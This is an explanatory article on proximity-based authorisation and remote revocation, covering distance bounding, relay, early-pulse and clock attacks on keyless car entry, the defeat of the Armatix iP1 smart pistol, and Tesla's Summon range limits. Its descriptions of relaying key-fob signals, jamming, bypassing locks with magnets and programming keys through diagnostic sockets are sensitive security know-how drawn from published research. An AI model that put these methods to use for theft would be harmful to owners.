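# Proximity-based authorisation and remote revocation for deployed AI systems

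## How a machine can be made to need permission

Proximity-based authorisation and remote revocation are two ways to keep control of a machine after it leaves its maker's or owner's hands. Under proximity-based authorisation, the machine works only while something else, usually a small device that an authorised person carries, is nearby. Remote revocation lets a distant party withdraw permission from a machine in use. Both are older than AI. Train drivers have long had to keep a handle or pedal pressed, so that the train stops if the driver collapses, and phone owners can disable a stolen handset remotely. Engineers now build or propose similar controls for robotaxis, drones, AI models and the chips that run them.

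A *gate* is a mechanism that lets a system operate only while a stated condition holds. The condition may be that a *token* is near, that the system is in a permitted place, or that a distant authority has recently renewed the system's permission. A token is a key fob, phone, badge or other object that holds a secret matched to the system. For example, a small delivery robot might be allowed to drive along the pavement only while an attendant's badge is within five metres.

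### The parts of a gate

Every gate has four parts. The first is the evidence, which for the robot is the badge's radio reply. The second is whatever checks that evidence, here a processor inside the robot. The third is the point where the gate blocks operation, such as the circuit that feeds the motors. The fourth is the default the designer chooses for when no answer comes.

*Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide to protecting computer networks from the US standards agency NIST, separates checking from blocking. A "policy decision point" decides whether to allow access, using evidence that can include the time and the requester's location, and a "policy enforcement point" opens or cuts the connection. The two can be in the same device or far apart, and an attacker can target either. Even a flawless check is useless if a thief can wire around the enforcement point. The guide also gives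 the example of airport security, where everyone past the checkpoint is treated as trusted. A robot that checks for the badge only at start-up has the same weakness, since the attendant could start it and then leave.

A gate that *fails closed* stops the system when no answer comes, and one that *fails open* lets it carry on. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require some machines to fail closed. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time, and autonomous mobile machinery with a remote supervisory function must not run while that function is inactive. Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) gives 20 January 2027 as the date the requirements become mandatory.

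### Challenge and response

A badge that only broadcast a password would be useless as evidence, because anyone with a radio could record and resend it. Most tokens therefore use *challenge and response*.

The maker first pairs the badge with the robot by putting a secret key in the badge and giving the robot a way to check answers made with that key. The robot receives either a copy of the secret key or a matching public key, which can verify answers but cannot produce them. When someone later switches the robot on, its processor generates a random number, called the challenge, and transmits it. The badge computes an answer, typically a digital signature, from the number and its secret key, and transmits the answer to the robot. The processor then checks the answer against the number it sent. A correct answer must have come from a device that holds the secret key, and the key itself is never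 transmitted during this exchange.

This works only if the robot sends a new number, or challenge, each time. If it repeated one, an eavesdropper who had recorded the first answer could replay it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), NIST's standard for proving identity online, requires a challenge of at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. The challenge must be unique over the token's lifetime or come from a random generator good enough to make a repeat extremely unlikely. Random challenges are also harder to predict than those from a simple counter. An attacker who could predict tomorrow's number could send it to the attendant's badge today, away from the robot, and use the answer tomorrow.

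A correct answer shows that the badge took part, but not where it was. In a *relay attack*, two accomplices exploit this by standing one beside the robot and one near the attendant, and forwarding the challenge and the answer over a data link. Every message is genuine. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, point out that relaying bypasses the cryptography altogether, and that smartphones and programmable radios have made it cheap.

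Some tokens respond only after a person presses a button on them. The NIST guidelines recommend this *presence check* to prevent malicious software from using a token without its owner's knowledge. The check does not measure distance, so the button could be in another city.

### Putting a ceiling on distance

A *proximity check* has to establish that the token is within a set distance. The robot could judge by signal strength, but a relay can amplify a signal. Travel time is much harder to fake, and *distance bounding* relies on it. The robot's processor times the exchange and computes a ceiling on the distance:

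d ≤ v(t_round − t_reply)/2

Here d is the true distance between robot and badge, and v is the highest speed at which any signal could travel. The time from sending the challenge to receiving the answer is t_round, and t_reply is the least time the badge needs to produce its answer. The challenge and the answer each travel d, so the two trips take at least 2d/v. Adding the badge's delay gives t_round ≥ 2d/v + t_reply, which rearranges to the bound d ≤ v(t_round − t_reply)/2.

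For radio, v is the speed of light, roughly 30 centimetres per nanosecond. The round trip to a badge five metres away takes about 33 nanoseconds. If the badge always takes 100 nanoseconds to reply, the robot should reject any answer that arrives later than about 133 nanoseconds after the challenge. If accomplices relay the exchange to a badge 300 metres away, the round trip alone takes two microseconds. Their equipment adds further delay, so the computed upper limit on the badge's distance rises above 300 metres. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* explains that an attacker in the middle can make a device look further away than it is, but cannot in principle make it look closer, because no information travels faster than light.

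That guarantee holds only if the robot's figures for t_reply and v are right. *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) calculates that a token appears about 15 centimetres closer for each nanosecond it replies faster than the verifier assumes. The paper describes an earlier prototype whose token took about 100 nanoseconds to reply. A dishonest owner with faster hardware could have appeared up to 15 metres closer, three times the delivery robot's permitted radius. Even if the token is honest, the verifier must allow for any variation in its reply time, and a relay can go undetected if its delay fits within that allowance. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) notes that these protocols detect only unexpected delay and infer a relay from it. An attacker who overclocks a slow token can offset the delay that the relay adds.

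Designers respond by moving the heavy computation out of the timed part. In a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, which Jangid and colleagues describe, the two devices first exchange random numbers and use them with the shared key to compute a string of secret bits. In the timed part that follows, the verifier sends single-bit challenges in quick succession, and the token answers each by looking up a bit. The verifier accepts if every answer is correct and arrives in time.

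The speed v also has to be that of the fastest signal available to an attacker, even if the honest devices use a slower one. Some early systems sent the challenge by radio and the answer by ultrasound, since sound is so slow that a few microseconds of processing hardly matter. But an accomplice near the token can relay the answer by radio to a second device beside the verifier, which plays it as ultrasound over the last metre. Carmakers apply the bound to radio pulses from keys and phones, and proposals for locating AI chips apply it to messages over optical fibre.

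### Stop commands and expiring licences

*Revocation* means withdrawing permission from a system already in use, and it comes in two forms that treat silence in opposite ways.

With a stop command, the machine runs until it receives a message to stop. This is quick and precise when the connection works. A thief can keep the message from arriving by loading the delivery robot into a metal-lined van. *Jamming*, which drowns the radio signal in noise, also blocks the message.

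An *expiring licence* lapses after a set time or amount of work unless the authority renews it. The owner of the stolen robot can let the licence lapse, and the thief's metal van helps by blocking any renewal. But the robot cannot tell whether it is in a thief's van or an underground car park, so an authorised user who loses the connection for long enough also loses the use of the robot. A longer licence reduces that risk but gives the thief more time. Expiry also brings back the freshness problem, because the thief could replay an old renewal. To prevent this, the robot should send a new random number with each request and accept only a renewal that includes it. If the licence runs on time, the robot also needs a clock that the thief cannot set back.

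Designers can make a machine halt both when it receives a stop signal and when a validation signal fails to appear. The European Union's regulation requires this of remote-controlled machinery.

### False stops and false permissions

A gate can make two kinds of error. A *false stop* halts a system that meets the condition, and a *false permission* lets a system run when it doesn't meet the condition. With a given sensor, making one error less frequent usually makes the other more frequent.

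Suppose the robot measures the distance to the badge once a second, with random errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of one metre. The attendant walks four metres behind. With the limit at exactly five metres, about one measurement in six comes out too long, so the robot halts every few seconds although nobody has broken the rule. If the operator raises the limit to seven metres to prevent this, false stops fall to about one measurement in 740, or one every twelve minutes. But the robot then accepts a badge six metres away, which the rule forbids, 84% of the time instead of about 16%. Requiring several bad readings in a row before stopping also reduces false stops, but it keeps the robot running for some seconds after the badge has gone, so reducing both errors requires a more accurate measurement.

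An attacker makes the choice harder, because the errors are no longer random. *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Apple engineers, considers a car that opens when it measures the owner's phone at less than five metres. An attacker can inject radio energy that looks like an early arrival of the phone's signal. A receiver with a strict threshold ignores the fake, but may also reject the real signal when it is weak. The engineers advise against such simple thresholds where security matters, and propose a different receiver with a proven limit on false acceptance.

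The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. For fingerprint and face readers, the NIST guidelines allow at most one false match in 10,000 but aim only to keep wrongful rejections below 5%, partly because a rejected person can usually try again. That rejection rate is acceptable for a login but may not be for a robot halfway across a road, because a false stop there can cause harm before the next reading.

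### Stopped and safe

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. In practice the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and switches on its hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases where this went badly. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2026 a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. In 2025 a food-delivery robot paused while crossing a road and held up a fire engine. In the worst of these cases, a car classified its surroundings as unsafe and stopped with a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. The reports show several ways stopping can do harm, but not how often it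 does, because the paper collected only cases that went wrong.

A system can fail closed without being fail-safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adopts definitions by Stolte and colleagues, under which a system is fail-safe only if it ends up in a safe state after a fault, and fail-unsafe if it cannot maintain one. A minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than a safe state allows. For example, a robot that freezes on a level crossing when its badge battery dies has failed closed, but it is not in a safe state and so has also failed unsafe.

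One remedy is to let the machine finish a short manoeuvre before it halts. The European Union's regulation permits a remote supervisor to move autonomous machinery to "a safe position and a safe state", provided the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera. The drawback is that a thief can also use the robot for a few more metres.

### Checks that an attacker can delete

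The simplest software gate is an instruction to stop if the badge is missing. Someone who controls the computer can delete that instruction, or change it so that the badge always appears to be present, and the rest of the program runs as before. The attacker doesn't have to break the cryptography. One person can work out the change and publish it for every robot of the same model.

A permission check is harder to remove when permission supplies something the machine needs to work. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) encrypts all the parameters of a trained neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network functions correctly only with the right key. Deleting a check would not help a thief, because the parameters would still be encrypted. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) derives the key from the hardware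 itself. The locked model is stored only in transformed form, and an authorised device restores it while running it, using a fingerprint of the device's own physical behaviour.

The protection depends heavily on which hardware fingerprint is used. One fingerprint counts the clock cycles a graphics chip needs for repeated additions. Its value has at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, and two different Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, produce the same one. Another fingerprint, drawn from the physical quirks of an individual chip's memory, is rated as infeasible to reverse-engineer.

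A robot's power circuit can also be built to require permission. If a separate chip with its own key must close the switch between the battery and the motors, an attacker cannot move the robot just by rewriting its main software. The attacker has to open the case and bypass the switch on each robot.

Copying may defeat either approach. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they assume a thief who has the locked model but no physical access to an authorised device. Someone with both may be able to copy the model from memory once the device has restored it. Likewise, an authority that has handed over a key cannot take it back from someone who kept a copy. Revocation therefore works only if the key stays inside hardware that can use it without revealing it.

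## Car keys and a pistol that unlock only near a token

Since 1999, carmakers have sold cars that open and start when the key is nearby, so researchers and thieves have had a long time to attack them. With *passive keyless entry and start*, the driver leaves the fob, which is the token, in a pocket, pulls the door handle and presses a button to start the engine. The designers meant the car to open only when the fob is beside it, and to start only when the fob is inside.

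The classic design relies on a short-range signal instead of measuring the distance between the car and the fob. The car transmits at a low frequency, around 130 kilohertz, which the fob normally picks up only within one or two metres. Typically the car sends short beacons, either all the time or when someone pulls the handle. A beacon wakes the fob, and the car then sends its identifier and a random challenge. The fob computes an answer with its secret key and returns it at a much higher frequency, which carries 10 to 100 metres. If the answer is correct, the doors unlock. Antennas inside the cabin run a similar exchange before the engine starts, so a fob outside the car can unlock the doors but cannot start the engine.

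The design treats any fob that receives the challenge as nearby, which is wrong if someone relays the challenge to a fob farther away.

### Relaying the challenge

In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Francillon, Danev and Capkun tested a relay that extended the signal's range on ten models from eight manufacturers, and it defeated all ten. Nine were cars, from compacts to luxury models costing more than $50,000, and the tenth was an aftermarket kit, which they tested only in the laboratory.

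The relay only had to carry the signal from the car to the fob, because the fob's own transmitter could reach the car directly. One antenna, held within 30 centimetres of the car, picked up the low-frequency challenge, and a second antenna near the fob reproduced it. Once the door was open, the attacker moved the first antenna into the cabin and started the engine the same way.

In one version, a cable joined the two antennas. The researchers used cables of 7, 30 and 60 metres, and the attack worked at every length on every model they were able to test, often without an amplifier. The other version used a radio link instead, because a cable is awkward to run through walls and may attract attention. They tested the link over 30 metres and expected it to reach further. With an amplifier, the second antenna could activate a fob in someone's pocket from 2 to 8 metres away, depending on the model.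 On the more sensitive models, an attacker could therefore hold the antenna near a window and use a fob lying on a table indoors. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000.

Stronger encryption would have made no difference, because the relay reproduced the radio signal without decoding it. Of the ten systems, only the aftermarket kit obviously lacked secure authentication, and the relay worked just as easily on the other nine.

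### How much delay the cars accepted

Since each extra nanosecond of round trip corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance, a microsecond of unexplained delay hides 150 metres.

Francillon and colleagues added longer and longer delays until each car stopped responding. The strictest model accepted 35 microseconds, which is enough to hide a fob more than five kilometres away. The most lenient accepted somewhere between 10 and 20 milliseconds, or at least 1,500 kilometres. (The paper's own distances are about twice as large, because it spends the whole delay on the outward trip.)

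The relay used less than 1% of the delay that the strictest car allowed. A signal moves through coaxial cable at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so it takes 150 nanoseconds to cover 30 metres. The fob's response takes another 100 nanoseconds to return through the air, for a total of 250 nanoseconds.

Lowering the limit alone would not have fixed this, because the fobs' response times varied too much. Over ten exchanges, the steadiest fob's response time varied by 11 microseconds and the worst fob's by 436. Either variation would hide a delay of a quarter of a microsecond. A limit tight enough to catch the relay would have locked out owners with genuine fobs, and the paper suggests that manufacturers set generous limits to avoid this. To open only for a fob within a metre, a car would need round-trip measurements that varied by no more than about 6 nanoseconds. The fobs on sale could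 not achieve this, but a laboratory device had already reduced the variation to 62 picoseconds, about a hundredth of that limit.

### Running without the fob

The tested cars checked for the fob at the start of a journey, but none stopped if it disappeared once the engine was running. Some beeped, and others gave no warning. Francillon and colleagues attribute this fail-open behaviour to safety, since a fob's battery can die on the motorway and stopping the car there would endanger the people in it. The same behaviour lets a thief drive until the tank is empty, and auto motor und sport's *Keyless-Systeme im Test* adds that a thief may be able to refuel with the engine on.

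A driver can still use the car when the fob's battery is dead. The fob usually contains a metal key for the door. To start the engine, the driver holds the fob against a particular spot, often the start button, where the car's magnetic field powers a chip in the fob. The field weakens with the cube of the distance, so this normally works only over a few centimetres, which makes the emergency mode a better proximity check than the everyday one. Francillon and colleagues suggested that owners worried about relay attacks could remove the battery, although they could not rule out a well-equipped attacker relaying the emergency mode too.

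Owners can also keep the fob in a metal case, which blocks the car's signal. Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026) describes some newer fobs with a motion sensor that switches the radio off after the fob has lain still for a while. This protects a key left on a hall table overnight, but not one that the owner has just put down or one in the pocket of someone walking through a car park.

The need to replace lost fobs creates a different weakness, because anyone who can use the procedure for pairing a new fob can make a key. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* (2026) describes thieves who get into the cabin, plug a programming tool into the diagnostic socket that mechanics use, and write a new key that the car accepts, all without the owner's fob.

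### Phones and Bluetooth

Phones that replaced fobs used a different radio but had the same basic problem. Bluetooth, the short-range radio in nearly every phone, uses the same frequencies and has the same range in both directions, so an attacker has to relay signals both ways. Amplifying both directions at once creates a feedback loop, like holding a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

In *Analog Physical-Layer Relay Attacks with Application to Bluetooth and Phase-Based Ranging*, Staat, Jansen and colleagues (2022) avoided the loop with a relay that senses which side is transmitting and amplifies only in that direction. They unlocked a 2019 Tesla Model 3 while the owner's phone was 69 metres away and started it while the phone was 67 metres away. In ordinary use, the car unlocked at 5 metres with the phone in the hand and at 1 metre with it in a back pocket. The difference suggests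 the car judged distance by signal strength, which falls when a body is in the way and rises when an attacker adds an amplifier.

The same relay worked across about 65 metres to open a Nuki smart lock, which is fitted to an existing front door. As extra checks, Nuki's phone app required the phone to have left the area around the home and come back, and it looked for implausible movements. These checks make an attack harder to arrange, but they depend partly on satellite positions, which an attacker may be able to fake.

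Some Bluetooth systems measure distance from the *phase* of the signal, meaning how far through its cycle the wave is when it returns. The devices exchange a series of pure tones at slightly different frequencies. The further apart the devices are, the more the phase changes from one tone to the next:

d = vΔφ/(4πΔf)

Here Δf is the step in frequency between two tones, Δφ is the change in phase, and v is again the speed of light. With tones one megahertz apart, the phase changes by 216 degrees per step for a device 90 metres away and by about 5 degrees for one 2 metres away. A relay can make the device at 90 metres appear to be 2 metres away by shifting the phase of each successive tone by the difference between these two values.

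Staat and colleagues demonstrated this on a commercial ranging system whose two devices were 88 to 93 metres apart. When they relayed the signals unaltered, the system measured roughly the true distance, so it would have caught the attack on the Tesla. When they also shifted the phases to imitate a separation of 2 metres, the measured distance fell accordingly. Phase is a position in a repeating cycle, so an attacker can shift it forwards or backwards, whereas a relay can only add to travel time. Since 2024, the Bluetooth standard has included Channel Sounding, a ranging method that can check phase measurements against the round-trip time.

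### Ultra-wideband and the search for the first pulse

Carmakers adopted *ultra-wideband* radio to counter relay attacks. It spreads its signal over a band about 500 megahertz wide, which allows pulses only two nanoseconds long. A chip can time such short pulses precisely enough to apply the travel-time bound over the short distances around a parked car. Jaguar Land Rover introduced the technology in 2018 and the Volkswagen group followed in 2019, according to Autorevue.

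The pulses also have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could send the answer early. In the format that Apple and Samsung phones use, the fob and car derive a new sequence of 4,096 positive and negative pulses for every message from a shared key. An attacker without the key has to hear the sequence before sending it, so their copy arrives late.

The weak point is deciding when the sequence arrived. Radio waves bounce off walls and other cars, so the receiver gets several overlapping copies. The copy that took the direct path arrives first, but it may have passed through the owner's body and be weaker than a reflection. Timing the stronger reflection would overestimate the distance, so the receiver finds the strongest match to the expected sequence and then searches backwards for a fainter one. In this format the pulses are usually too weak to read one by one, so the receiver looks for an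 overall resemblance to the sequence, and noise can sometimes resemble a faint early copy.

Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021), in *Ghost Peak*, produced such noise deliberately. Their device waited for a genuine message and transmitted a random pulse sequence over it, without any knowledge of the key. They tested it on pairs of devices placed 5 to 15 metres apart indoors, including iPhones, an AirTag tracker, a HomePod speaker and development kits from two other chipmakers. Between 1.9% and 4.3% of distance measurements were too short, depending on the pair. The largest reduction was just over 12 metres, but the attacker could not choose the size of each reduction. The equipment cost about $65.

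Even a 4% success rate is a problem for a gate that measures continually, because the attacker gets many attempts. If each measurement independently had a 2% chance of being short enough, the attacker would have an even chance of success after about 35 of them. The paper contrasts its results with a usual target for access gates of about one false acceptance in a million. A car could require several short readings in a row. Three consecutive successes at 4% each would happen about once in 16,000 tries, again assuming independence. But this could keep the real driver waiting, because a key moving in a pocket also gives erratic readings and the driver expects the door to open within a fraction of a second.

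Leu and colleagues attacked the distance measurement in experiments that did not include a car. Whether a particular car would have opened depends on how its software uses that measurement. The receiver that Apple's engineers proposed in 2023, which has a proven limit on false acceptance, addresses this same search for the first arrival. A rival pulse format sends fewer and stronger pulses, which a receiver can check individually. This format's security is easier to demonstrate, and Volkswagen appears to have chosen it for keyless entry.

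### Attacking the clocks

Another attack targets the reply time that the car subtracts in the distance formula, without altering the pulse sequence. The two devices have separate clocks, and the ultra-wideband standard lets each run up to 20 parts per million fast or slow, so the clocks can differ by up to 40 parts per million even without an attack. Over a reply time of two milliseconds, that difference comes to 80 nanoseconds, or an error of 12 metres in the measured distance.

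In the simplest form of ranging, with one message each way, the car's chip corrects for the disagreement. A slow clock also makes the fob transmit at a slightly low radio frequency, so the chip works out the clock error from the frequency it receives. Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023), in *Time for Change*, found that an attacker can supply a false frequency. Their device received the genuine reply and retransmitted it slightly lower. The receiving chip concluded that the other clock was slow, subtracted too much time, and reported too short a distance. The reduction is

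Δd = v × t_reply × δ/2

where δ is the false difference between the clocks. With a reply time of five milliseconds, a false difference of only 13 parts per million removes 10 metres.

With that reply time, the measured distance between commercial chips 10 metres apart fell to about zero and stayed there. In principle the attack works on every measurement, and the attacker can choose the measured distance or lower it gradually, as though the owner were walking up to the car. The attack also worked from 5 metres with the responding device in another room, behind a wall or a window. Checking the pulses more carefully would not help, because the attacker retransmits the genuine ones.

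The attack fails against *double-sided ranging*, which uses extra messages to cancel out the clock errors. The Apple and Samsung products that Anliker and colleagues examined use double-sided ranging by default. Other products and several open-source projects do not, and the researchers found no public documentation from any chipmaker recommending one mode over the other for security.

They also calculated that an attack on the 2023 draft of the next ultra-wideband standard could shorten the measured distance by more than 90 metres. The draft stretched each message over several milliseconds to improve range. It placed the timing mark at the start, in a part that an attacker can predict, and the secret bits later. An attacker could start a counterfeit message early and send it slightly slowly, so that the genuine secret bits arrive just in time to be copied into it. Double-sided ranging does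 not prevent this, and the paper proposes a separate countermeasure. No hardware for the draft existed, so the attack could not be tested in practice.

### Cars on the road in 2026

ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, has tried a simple relay on more than 850 keyless cars over ten years. Its *Zehn Jahre Keyless-Test* reported in August 2026 that testers could still open almost half of the cars and start about one in three.

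Other accounts of the same test series give very different totals. From ADAC's list of models, auto motor und sport counted 710 that the testers opened, or about 84%, and 682 that they also started. That count fits Help Net Security's report in June that only about 15% were adequately protected, but Autorevue puts the better-protected share at around 70%. The lower failure rates may describe recent models and the higher ones the whole decade, but ADAC doesn't say so in its announcement. None of these totals shows what share of cars now on sale a thief could open.

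ADAC's list marks 68 cars as protected by ultra-wideband, and its relay attack failed on all of them. The testers opened and started Audi A3s first registered in 2015 and 2017, but not those registered from 2020, which have ultra-wideband. ADAC also names 15 makers, including BYD, Fiat, Honda, MG and Opel, that had no adequately protected cars among those tested. The club says the better technology adds little to the cost of a car.

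In these tests, ultra-wideband did well against the attack thieves are known to use. ADAC's extender only lengthens the radio path, so the tests don't show whether ultra-wideband resists false early pulses or manipulated clocks. Autorevue also reports that ADAC cannot yet judge phone keys in general, because independent tests are lacking.

Bianchi, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 35 attacks on keyless entry published since 2005. They conclude that codebreaking has become harder, but that the types of attack have changed little in 15 years and relay attacks remain a threat. They consider ultra-wideband promising but say it needs sturdier implementations. They state that carmakers have adopted none of the defences proposed in the research literature. That seems too strong, since cars that measure a signal's travel time use the central idea of the 2011 paper, even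 if they don't follow its protocol.

Having an ultra-wideband chip does not guarantee that a car is protected, though. The survey cites a report that thieves could still relay the Bluetooth signal of a Tesla equipped with ultra-wideband, because the car was not using it to check distance. Autorevue lists Tesla among the brands for which ADAC had found no protected model.

Theft statistics show that electronic theft is common but don't separate out relay attacks. In the Netherlands, 59% of passenger cars stolen in 2025 had keyless entry, according to figures from the country's vehicle crime bureau cited by Help Net Security, but this doesn't show how the thieves got in. The Independent's *Why keyless cars are easy pickings* reports that 58% of vehicle thefts in Britain in the year to March 2024 involved manipulating the signals of remote locks, four times the level of 2018–19. Remote locks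 include fobs with buttons, which have other weaknesses.

### The Armatix iP1

The German company Armatix built the same kind of proximity check into the iP1, a .22-calibre pistol that reached American dealers in 2014 and uses a wristwatch as its token. The owner unlocks the watch with a PIN, and the pistol is then meant to fire only within about 25 centimetres of it. When someone grips the pistol, it exchanges radio signals with the watch. If the watch sends the correct response, an electromagnet inside the pistol releases the firing mechanism. A child who finds the pistol in a drawer, or an attacker who takes it from its owner, should be unable to fire it.

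In July 2017, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, a security researcher known as Plore presented three ways to defeat the iP1. Plore relayed the signals between the pistol and the watch, so that the pistol fired with the watch more than three metres away. Plore also used a radio transmitter to drown out the watch's signal, so that the pistol would not fire even in the wearer's hand. In the third attack, Plore placed about $15 worth of magnets against the pistol. They moved the part that the electromagnet was supposed to control, and the pistol fired with no watch present.

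The relay defeats the proximity check, as it does with a car. The remedy is again to measure the signal's travel time, but a pistol leaves little room for error. A signal travels 25 centimetres and back in 1.7 nanoseconds. The ultra-wideband devices in the Ghost Peak experiments were normally accurate to within 10 to 20 centimetres. That is ample for a car door, but an error of that size is most of the distance between wrist and hand.

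Jamming is a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker only wants to stop the owner from using the gun. Measuring distance more accurately doesn't help, because the radio still has to receive the token's reply. Leu and colleagues blocked ultra-wideband measurements too, although an industry group had described the technology as immune to jamming. The effect depends on what the device does when it gets no signal. The iP1 fails closed, meaning it stays locked, so jamming it during a struggle leaves the owner with a pistol that doesn't work. A flat watch battery would have the same effect. Jamming a car fob is mostly a nuisance, since the driver has a metal key and can hold the fob to the start button. A car thief gains more by jamming the fob as the owner presses the lock button and walks off. The car never receives the command and stays unlocked, though the thief still cannot start it.

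The magnets bypass the lock by acting directly on the enforcement point, without any radio exchange. No improvement to the watch, the cryptography or the distance measurement would have stopped them. A thief who writes a new key through a car's diagnostic socket also skips the proximity check. These attacks are especially damaging for a stolen machine, because a thief at home has plenty of time and doesn't need to be near the owner.

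Armatix replied that the pistol was meant to prevent immediate use by someone who seizes or finds it, not to resist a prepared attacker. This is a fair answer to the relay attack, which requires equipment close to both the gun and a watch that is probably on the owner's wrist. It is a weaker answer to the magnet attack, since an attacker only has to buy magnets to prepare. It does not address jamming, which can stop the owner from firing in self-defence.

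Later makers have disagreed about whether to keep the token. SmartGunz, an American company, kept it but moved it closer to the gun, putting a radio tag in a ring or glove that the shooter wears. LodeStar's prototype, demonstrated in 2022, could be unlocked by fingerprint, phone or PIN pad. Biofire, which announced its 9 mm pistol in 2023, dropped the token and unlocks the gun by fingerprint or face. The pistol has no radio link for an attacker to relay or jam, and no token for the owner to leave in another room, but it can fail to unlock for its owner because of wet fingers, gloves or a covered face. Biofire also replaced the mechanical link between trigger and firing pin with an electronic one, so the electronics that recognise the owner also control firing. An attacker with the gun on a workbench can still tamper with those electronics directly.

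## Tesla's Summon and the nearby phone

Carmakers treat a nearby key as evidence that the right person is at the door, and Tesla also treats a nearby phone as evidence that someone is supervising an empty car. Its *Actually Smart Summon* feature drives the car across a car park to its owner, or to a point the owner picks on a map. The car steers around obstacles while the owner watches from outside, ready to stop it through a phone app. Tesla classes the feature as Level 2 on the driving-automation scale of SAE, an engineering standards body, which means a person must supervise it throughout. Tesla launched it in September 2024 and raised its top speed from 6 to 8 mph (13 km/h) in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla increases Actually Smart Summon speed by 33% in new FSD update* (2026).

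### Within 85 metres

Tesla's *Summon*, a chapter of the American Model S owner's manual, states that the phone must be connected to the car and within 85 metres of it. Beyond that distance, the car slows to 5 km/h, and the app vibrates the phone and shows a warning. The car pauses at 100 metres, and beyond 105 metres it stops and ends the session. At 5 km/h it takes about 11 seconds to cover the 15 metres between slowing and pausing, which gives the user some time to walk after it. The slow zone also makes measurement errors less disruptive, because a reading a few metres too long slows the car without stopping it.

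Tesla does not explain in the manual how the car measures this distance. When the user asks the car to come to them, it uses the phone's GPS position as its destination. Tesla also says that Summon may abort if GPS data is missing or mobile coverage is poor. These details suggest but do not prove that the car compares its GPS position with the phone's instead of timing a radio signal. If so, an attacker could fake closeness by falsifying the phone's position, without the relays that thieves use against key fobs.

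The permitted distance varies widely by country. In the Irish Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Summon*, the phone must be within 6 metres and the car may travel only 20 metres per session, compared with 475 metres in the American manual. For the Model X in China, Tesla sets the range at 15 metres. In its 2019 release notes for Smart Summon, the current feature's predecessor, Tesla had already attributed the six-metre limit to regulators in some countries. Not Tesla App's *Statistics Overview* reproduces those notes.

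A user six metres away can walk round the car and look behind it. From 85 metres, a bollard one metre tall looks about as big as a 7-millimetre object at arm's length, and the car hides anything on its far side. Tesla tells users to keep a clear line of sight but describes no check that they have one. Someone inside a shop 30 metres away would be within range even if they couldn't see the car.

### A button that has to stay pressed

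Summon also moves the car only while the user holds down a button in the app. Engineers call this a *hold-to-run* control. Like the train driver's handle, it in effect checks for the user's presence throughout the journey. It fails closed, since a user who faints or drops the phone also lets go of the button.

Summon also cancels if the phone loses its connection or goes to sleep, so it does not rely only on a stop command sent when the user lifts their thumb. In effect, the car's permission to move expires after a very short time unless the user renews it by keeping their thumb down.

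The designer has to decide how long the car can keep moving after it loses its connection. A limit of a fifth of a second would stop the car at every brief interruption in the mobile network. With a limit of two seconds, a car at 8 mph could travel another seven metres after the link failed before it began to brake. In 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for its limits on delay and lost connections. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers on the feature's restrictions, safeguards and data transmission confidential permanently.

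Stopping when the phone is out of range also has a drawback. *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (Teslarati, 2026) describes an attempt to summon a Model Y from outside a gym in heavy rain. The car turned the wrong way, drove out of range and stopped in the middle of the car park, and the writer had to sprint across to retrieve it. The gate worked as Tesla designed it, but it left an empty car in other drivers' way. Robotaxis that stop in traffic to wait for a remote human cause the same problem on a larger scale.

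### The regulator's investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 on 6 January 2025 after reports of 16 crashes, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document, summarises the reports. Twelve were complaints about the older Smart Summon. The other four, one complaint and three media reports, described cars that failed to detect posts or parked vehicles while using the new version. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probing About 2.6M Tesla Vehicles Over Remote Driving Feature* (2025) describes one complaint in which a Model Y in Henderson, Nevada, abruptly turned left and struck a parked vehicle. Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal order that requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation, but that order covers only publicly accessible roads.

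The agency planned to examine the car's top speed, its use on public roads, the user's line of sight, and whether delays in the app's connection increased the stopping distance. The new version had a longer range than the old one and showed live camera video, but NHTSA noted that users also experienced more delay. The agency knew of several alleged crashes in which the user had too little time to react, or in which releasing the button did not stop the car soon enough.

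Ten days later, in *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how far the user had been from the car in each crash, and how long before or after the impact the user had released the button. The agency could use those figures to separate crashes in which the user never tried to stop the car from those in which the command came too late, and to check whether crashes were more common when the user was far away.

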